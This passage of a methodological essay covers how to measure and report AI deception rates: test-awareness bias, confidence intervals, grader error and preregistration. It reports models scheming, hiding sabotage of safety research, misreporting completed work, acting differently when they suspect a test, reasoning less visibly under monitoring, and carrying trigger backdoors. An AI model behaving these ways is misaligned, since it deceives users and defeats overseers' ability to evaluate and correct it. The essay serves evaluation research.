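Suppose that a model is aware of being tested in a share *a* of test rollouts, and that its rate when unaware equals its rate in real use. The error in the measured rate is then

bias = a × (rate when aware − rate when unaware)

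The number of rollouts does not appear in this formula, so a larger sample does not reduce the bias. The experiments that edited the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini suggest how large the bias could be. Removing thoughts about being tested raised covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered covert actions from 24.5% to 18.6%, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25*. If 24.2% were the rate in real use, a test with 1,000 rollouts would give about 13.2%, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. With 100,000 rollouts, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points, but the estimate would still be about 11 points too low.

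GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 26.8% of scheming-test rollouts and 0.018% of real conversations. Nearly all of the test mentions came from one test set, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which made up about 6,000 of the 10,000 rollouts and had a rate of 43.7%. The other 14 sets combined had a rate of about 1.8%, still around 100 times the rate in real conversations.

In eight of those 14 sets, the reasoning never mentioned an alignment test, but the separate copy of GPT-5.2 that classified the finished rollouts identified nearly all of them as tests. Discarding only the rollouts that explicitly mention a test may therefore leave most of the bias in place.

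Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognizing tests. The separate copy classified 5.1% of them as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations. Explicit mentions of being tested were rarer in the simulation (0.007%) than in real traffic. A reply in a forum thread about the work by Williams and colleagues suggests that this is because models sometimes suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happened less often in the simulation.

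The bias can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A team therefore can't assume that its test gives a lower bound on misbehavior in use.

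An evaluator also can't measure the effect of test awareness on one model and reuse the result for later models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares two Anthropic models on a task that invites cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A correction estimated on Fable 5.1 would therefore have been far too small for Fable 5.2, though the comparison uses a single environment and peralice calls the work very tentative.

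Readers cannot tell whether to adjust the measured deception rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 up or down to account for the model's awareness of being tested. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, an examination of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

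The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found even more frequent awareness in a pre-release test of Mythos 5.2. The model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of rollouts, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It did not necessarily conclude that it was. With so few unaware rollouts, a team can hardly estimate the bias by comparing them with aware ones. A test with 1,000 rollouts would contain about 40 in which the model did not raise the question, and those would probably come from unusual scenarios. The team would have to change the model's awareness directly or compare the test with real use.

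### Conversations and events outside the sample

OpenAI's rates describe only part of its traffic. The researchers used conversations with Thinking models from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and all use through other companies' software. Several of the excluded uses involve long tasks with tools, where a model has more chances to misreport its work, so the rate of 207 per 100,000 for lying about tools may not hold there.

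No other developer has published a comparable check against its own traffic. The method might work as well elsewhere, but the evidence comes from one company and one family of models. A new product feature could also change what users ask for, and saved conversations would not contain the new requests.

The deception counts also depend on models' readable reasoning, which may become less informative. The UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI found agents write much less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening,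 some faster than the researchers had expected. If a new model's reasoning no longer reveals its intent, the forecast and the observed rate would both miss the deception, so comparing them would not expose the problem.

A simulation of one million conversations is too small to measure the rarest failures. A catastrophic act of deception that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in it, and a single case would fall far short of the ten that the audit requires. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations in which misbehavior is more likely and then correcting for that choice, much as importance sampling does. But if the danger comes from a new ability that old conversations never prompt the model to use, no selection of them will reveal it.

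## How to report a low deception rate

Readers learn little from a figure such as "0.5% of rollouts" without the facts behind it. The research team already has those facts and can state most of them in a few words.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Deceptive rollouts and total rollouts | One case in 200 and 50 in 10,000 both give 0.5%, but the first is compatible with a true rate above 2%. |
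| Number of scenarios, and rollouts of each | Rollouts of one scenario resemble each other, so 16 scenarios run 50 times contain less information than 800 run once. |
| How the team chose and discarded scenarios | Keeping only scenarios that produced deception raises the rate, and dropping awkward ones can lower it. |
| Model version, temperature and other settings | The same model can deceive far more or less often at another temperature. |
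| The interval and its method | Readers can see how far chance could have moved the figure, and whether the method suits a small count. |
| The grader's sensitivity and specificity | When deception is rare, mistaken flags can outnumber real cases. |
| Number of comparisons | Twenty comparisons at the 5% threshold produce about one false alarm even if nothing differs. |

Readers also need the definition of deception and the number of rollouts that received no label.

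### From 4 flags in 800 to a published sentence

Suppose a team writes 20 scenarios and drops four because the model misunderstands the task. It runs each of the other 16 scenarios 50 times at temperature 1, and its grader flags 4 of the 800 rollouts as deceptive. All four come from one scenario, in which the model has missed a deadline and a manager asks about its progress. It would be hasty to summarize this result as "The model deceives 0.5% of the time."

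The division is correct, but readers could conclude from the sentence that the model deceives about once in every 200 answers, whatever the situation. In the test, it deceived in 8% of rollouts of the deadline scenario and in none of the others. The 0.5% also depends on how many other scenarios the team wrote. If none of the others produced deception, the rate would have been 2% with three other scenarios and 0.08% with 99.

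The concentration in one scenario is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If every scenario had the same rate, the chance that all four flags would fall in the same one is

(49/799) × (48/798) × (47/797) = 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,600.

The team then needs to check the labels, because a grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of honest rollouts would produce about four flags even if the model never deceived. Suppose two researchers read the four flagged rollouts and agree that all are deceptive. They also read a random 200 of the 796 unflagged rollouts and find no deception. At 95% confidence, the 796 could still include up to about ten deceptive rollouts, which would raise the rate to 1.75%.

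The right interval depends on the claim.

| Claim about | Result | 95% interval or upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline scenario | 4 of 50 (8%) | 3% to 19% |
| Any one of the other 15 | 0 of 50 | up to 5.8% |
| These 16 scenarios together | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 0.2% to 1.3% |
| Similar scenarios in general | 0.5% | roughly 0.1% to 2.8% |

The data in the last row are 16 scenario averages, fifteen of them 0 and one 0.08. Their standard deviation is 0.02, and dividing by √16 gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. That is twice the 0.25 points that 800 independent rollouts would give, so the effective sample size is a quarter of 800, or about 200. One case in 200 gives a Wilson interval of 0.1% to 2.8%.

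This interval is rough because the estimate of how much scenarios differ comes from a single scenario. The sample could also have missed scenarios in which the model always deceives. If these made up 17% of similar scenarios, a random draw of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

A sound summary could read:

> The model (version of 1 September, temperature 1) deceived in 4 of 800 rollouts, 50 in each of 16 scenarios. All four cases came from one scenario about a missed deadline (4 of 50, or 8%; 95% Wilson interval 3% to 19%). The average rate across similar scenarios is roughly 0.1% to 2.8%. The team wrote 20 scenarios and dropped four that the model misunderstood. Two people confirmed all four flagged cases, then checked 200 of the 796 unflagged rollouts and found no missed cases. The team tested no other models or settings.

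An abstract or a headline has no room for all this, but it can include a short sentence such as "The model deceived in 4 of 800 rollouts, all in one of 16 scenarios", which is much harder to misread than "0.5%".

### What four documents from 2026 disclose

Four documents cannot represent the field, but they show which of these items are easy to find. Two of them, the study of confidence and deception by Asad and colleagues and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), can be compared in detail. The system card is a safety report on a family of models and includes a deployment simulation for the largest one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

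| Item | Asad and colleagues | OpenAI, deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Count and denominator | Rates, with the number of labeled responses behind each | Rates per 100,000 turns |
| Scenarios and rollouts | 100, 300 and 334 items, one response to each per instruction | Real ChatGPT conversations, each with a new final reply |
| Choice of scenarios | Names the parts of each benchmark it used | Random sample of text conversations from users who allow this use |
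| Model and settings | Exact models; temperature 0.7 unless the developer recommends another | GPT-5.6 Sol, with the mix of reasoning efforts found in deployment |
| Uncertainty | McNemar tests for changes in deception rates; bootstrap intervals for changes in the models' stated confidence | Fisher's exact test at the 10% level; median simulation error of a factor of 1.5 |
| Grader error | Precision and recall against human labels | Warns of lower precision for fabricated facts |
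| Comparisons | All 15 paired comparisons of deception rates, with p-values | States that it made no correction for multiple comparisons |

Asad and colleagues give no intervals in their main table of deception rates, but readers can calculate them from the denominators in an appendix. GLM-4.7-Flash's 1% on ThoughtCrime is one flagged response among 97, which gives a Wilson interval from 0.2% to 5.6%. Three more responses have no label because the model never finished its reasoning or the grader's reply was unreadable. If all three were deceptive, the rate would be 4%.

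Readers can also calculate the grader's specificity from the appendix, but not from the headline F1 score. In a validation sample labeled by people, the grader flagged 88.9% of deceptive responses and left 88.6% of honest ones unflagged. At that specificity, it would have wrongly flagged about 11 of the 97 ThoughtCrime responses. It flagged only one, so it evidently wrongly flags responses less often on ThoughtCrime than in the validation sample.

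The other two benchmarks are more worrying. Under the neutral instruction, GPT-OSS-20B had measured deception rates of 8% on MASK and 11% on DeceptionBench. A grader that wrongly flags 11.4% of honest responses could produce both figures even if the model never deceived. Readers would need the grader's specificity on each benchmark to know whether this happened. Three other models graded 600 of the study's responses and agreed with the original grader on 70% to 82% of them.

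The study reports every p-value, so readers can apply their own correction for multiple comparisons. The deception rate differs significantly between plain and persuasive instructions in two of the 15 comparisons, with p < 0.001 in one and p = 0.003 in the other. The Bonferroni threshold for 15 comparisons is 0.0033, so the first result is well below it and the second is just below it.

OpenAI reports four significant changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, two in disallowed content and two in misaligned behavior. In misaligned behavior, concealed uncertainty fell by 10% and misrepresentation of completed work fell by about 30%. If OpenAI tested around 20 categories, as it did for GPT-5.4, up to two would be expected to pass the 10% significance threshold by chance. OpenAI states that it did not correct for multiple comparisons, so readers can allow for this, but the text does not give the counts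 they would need to redo the tests.

Reporting varies even within the same system card. For a cybersecurity test by the company Irregular, OpenAI lists full counts, such as 5 of 44 easy challenges and 10 of 77 medium ones. OpenAI gives the UK AI Security Institute's score on another cybersecurity test as 95.0% ± 9.8%, a range that extends to an impossible 104.8%. Another test measures whether a different model can detect false promises of background work by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. OpenAI says that each result for Sol depends on only two to five positive cases and calls the apparent decline highly uncertain.

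The institute also placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage of safety research had already begun. The model continued the sabotage in about 1% of rollouts, and in 76% of those cases it hid this from the user. OpenAI's summary gives no counts for either figure, so readers have to infer the sample size. A share that rounds to 76% requires at least 17 cases (13 of 17), and at a rate of about 1%, that means the test probably had more than 1,000 rollouts.

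The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the number of tasks but not the number of flags. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the counts were 10 and 20, this would be weak evidence of a real difference (p = 0.10), but if they were 100 and 200, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

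Studies of agents in particular need to report where the tools' responses came from, as Ruan and colleagues do. Another model, GPT-4o, simulated the tools for every tested model and setting, generating responses from the tools' descriptions. Differences between the tested models therefore can't come from different simulators, but the rates may not hold with real tools.

Some system cards use many scenarios with few repetitions. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's automated audit ran 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios. You learn far more about unseen scenarios from two sessions in each of those than from the invented study's 50 rollouts in each of 16 scenarios.

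Two reviews cover tests of language models in general. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that many of these tests lack the statistical rigor to support meaningful conclusions, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* says that adoption of better methods is uneven.

### Claims that need a rate and claims that do not

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) question whether studies of scheming measure a tendency at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herb Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that his trainers had been unconsciously prompting them.

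Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming similarly relies on anecdotes and has too few control conditions. In one famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the site TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had.

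A common argument is that one well-documented case can prove that a model has a capability, even without a measured rate. The original insider-trading study, for example, presented its single scenario as an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how often such behavior occurs in practice.

One case of deception is enough to show that a model can deceive, provided the case is hard to explain as an accident. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question may be a slip, but an accident is much less plausible when a model reasons about hiding a trade and then gives its boss a false explanation. One case is also enough to refute a claim that a model never deceives.

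| Claim | Does it need a rate? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The model can deceive in this way | No | One documented case that chance or prompting cannot easily explain |
| The model does not always follow its rules | No | One confirmed violation |
| The model tends to deceive under pressure | Yes | Rates with and without the pressure |
| Model A deceives more than model B | Yes | Both rates and an interval for the difference |
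| Training reduced deception | Yes | Rates before and after, with the same scenarios and grader |
| Users will rarely encounter deception | Yes | An upper bound from representative conversations |

A study can mislead readers when it has evidence for the first claim but uses the language of the third. Summerfield and colleagues quote an Apollo Research abstract that says models can recognize scheming as a viable strategy and "readily engage in such behaviours". Recognizing the strategy is a capability, but "readily" describes how often the models use it.

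They answer the argument from capability by pointing out that a model that deceives only when instructed poses a different level of risk, because people can instruct it not to. They also compare a single case of deception to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out, where only repetition can show whether the player cheats or made a mistake. Ruan and colleagues test capability separately, measuring both when models scheme of their own accord and how well they scheme when given guidance.

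Both sides are right about different claims, and repeating a test usually takes little enough effort that a team can satisfy both. A team that has found one striking rollout can run the scenario another 50 times and report how often the behavior appears. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the need to publish early sometimes justifies a less thorough study, since models change every few months, but they think the field has put too much weight on speed.

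A claim about a tendency also needs a control. In the invented study, the team could write a version of the deadline scenario in which the model finished on time and has no missed deadline to hide. If the model misreported its progress just as often there, the missed deadline would not be the cause. If the team found no cases in 50 control rollouts, compared with 4 in 50 in the original, the p-value would be 0.12, which is weak evidence of a difference. With no cases in 200 control rollouts, it would be 0.001. The team should also rerun the original scenario, because they chose it for its high count, so the 8% is probably somewhat too high.

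### Wording a result of zero

No finite test can show that a model never deceives, so a team reporting a low rate should state what it looked for, how many rollouts it searched, and how high the rate could still be.

Without the deadline scenario, the team in the invented study would have found no deception in 750 rollouts. It could then report an average rate of at most 0.4% across the other 15 scenarios, but it should add that up to 18% of similar scenarios could regularly lead to deception. If the grader catches only half of all cases, the 0.4% limit rises to 0.8%.

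Developers often word such results carefully. In a report on its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of long-horizon strategic deception, which limits the claim to what the monitoring could find. Readers need the number of completions and the monitor's sensitivity to turn that into an upper bound. Anthropic also reports another kind of incident in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could mean one in 20,000 or one in 10 million, so a count would be more informative.

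The UK AI Security Institute found "no confirmed instances" of unprompted sabotage by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. A count of confirmed cases is useful if the report also gives the number of suspected cases that reviewers rejected, because the count depends on their standard of proof. The institute cautioned that its scenarios had limited coverage and that the model sometimes showed awareness of being tested. OpenAI added a similar caution to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it, saying that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

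A measured rate of zero is also only as reliable as the method used to obtain it. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but its simulation of GPT-5.4 had badly underestimated that behavior. The company has since changed its software, but this zero is still less certain than the sample size alone would suggest.

### Relative and absolute changes

The GPT-5.6 simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, a 40% increase. OpenAI reports both the relative and the absolute figures, and readers need both to judge a change that sounds alarming as a percentage increase but negligible as 0.02 percentage points. Over a billion turns, the change would add about 200,000 violations.

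Low rates also need to be reported to more decimal places than high ones. If two rates round to 0.05% and 0.07%, the increase between them could be anywhere from 18% to 67%, so readers could not have worked out the 40% increase themselves. Reporting rates per 100,000 avoids this problem.

When counts are small, relative changes are mostly noise. If a new version of the model in the invented study deceived in 2 of 800 rollouts instead of 4, the team could report that deception had halved, but Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.69. Reporting both counts and an interval for the difference is safer.

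A relative change in a test also does not reliably carry over to real use, as the two very different results of OpenAI's anti-scheming training showed.

### Deciding in advance

Several reasonable decisions could change the invented study's result. The team could drop the deadline scenario as unrealistic, which would reduce the rate to zero, or count vague progress reports as deceptive, which might double it. A team that makes such decisions after seeing the results may unknowingly favor the answer it hoped for.

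Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting or examining the data, the team publishes a dated plan that states the definition of deception, the grader's instructions, the scenarios and the rule for discarding them, the number of rollouts and the main comparisons. OpenAI preregistered its GPT-5.4 forecasts, so readers could see how later corrections changed the p-values. Summerfield and colleagues recommend both preregistration and adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together.

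Even without a public plan, a team can set its inclusion rules early and report what it excluded. Asad and colleagues did this in an experiment on models that others had trained to answer falsely whenever a trigger appeared. Before looking at the confidence scores they wanted to study, they decided to include only combinations of model and trigger with at least 90% correct answers without the trigger, at most 60% with it, and enough readable confidence reports. Six of the 12 combinations qualified.

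A team can't anticipate every fault when it writes its plan. Sticking to a fixed plan would have meant publishing the false gap of 0.40 for o1, which a scoring bug caused. A team that departs from its plan for a reason like this should report both the planned and the corrected results and explain what went wrong.
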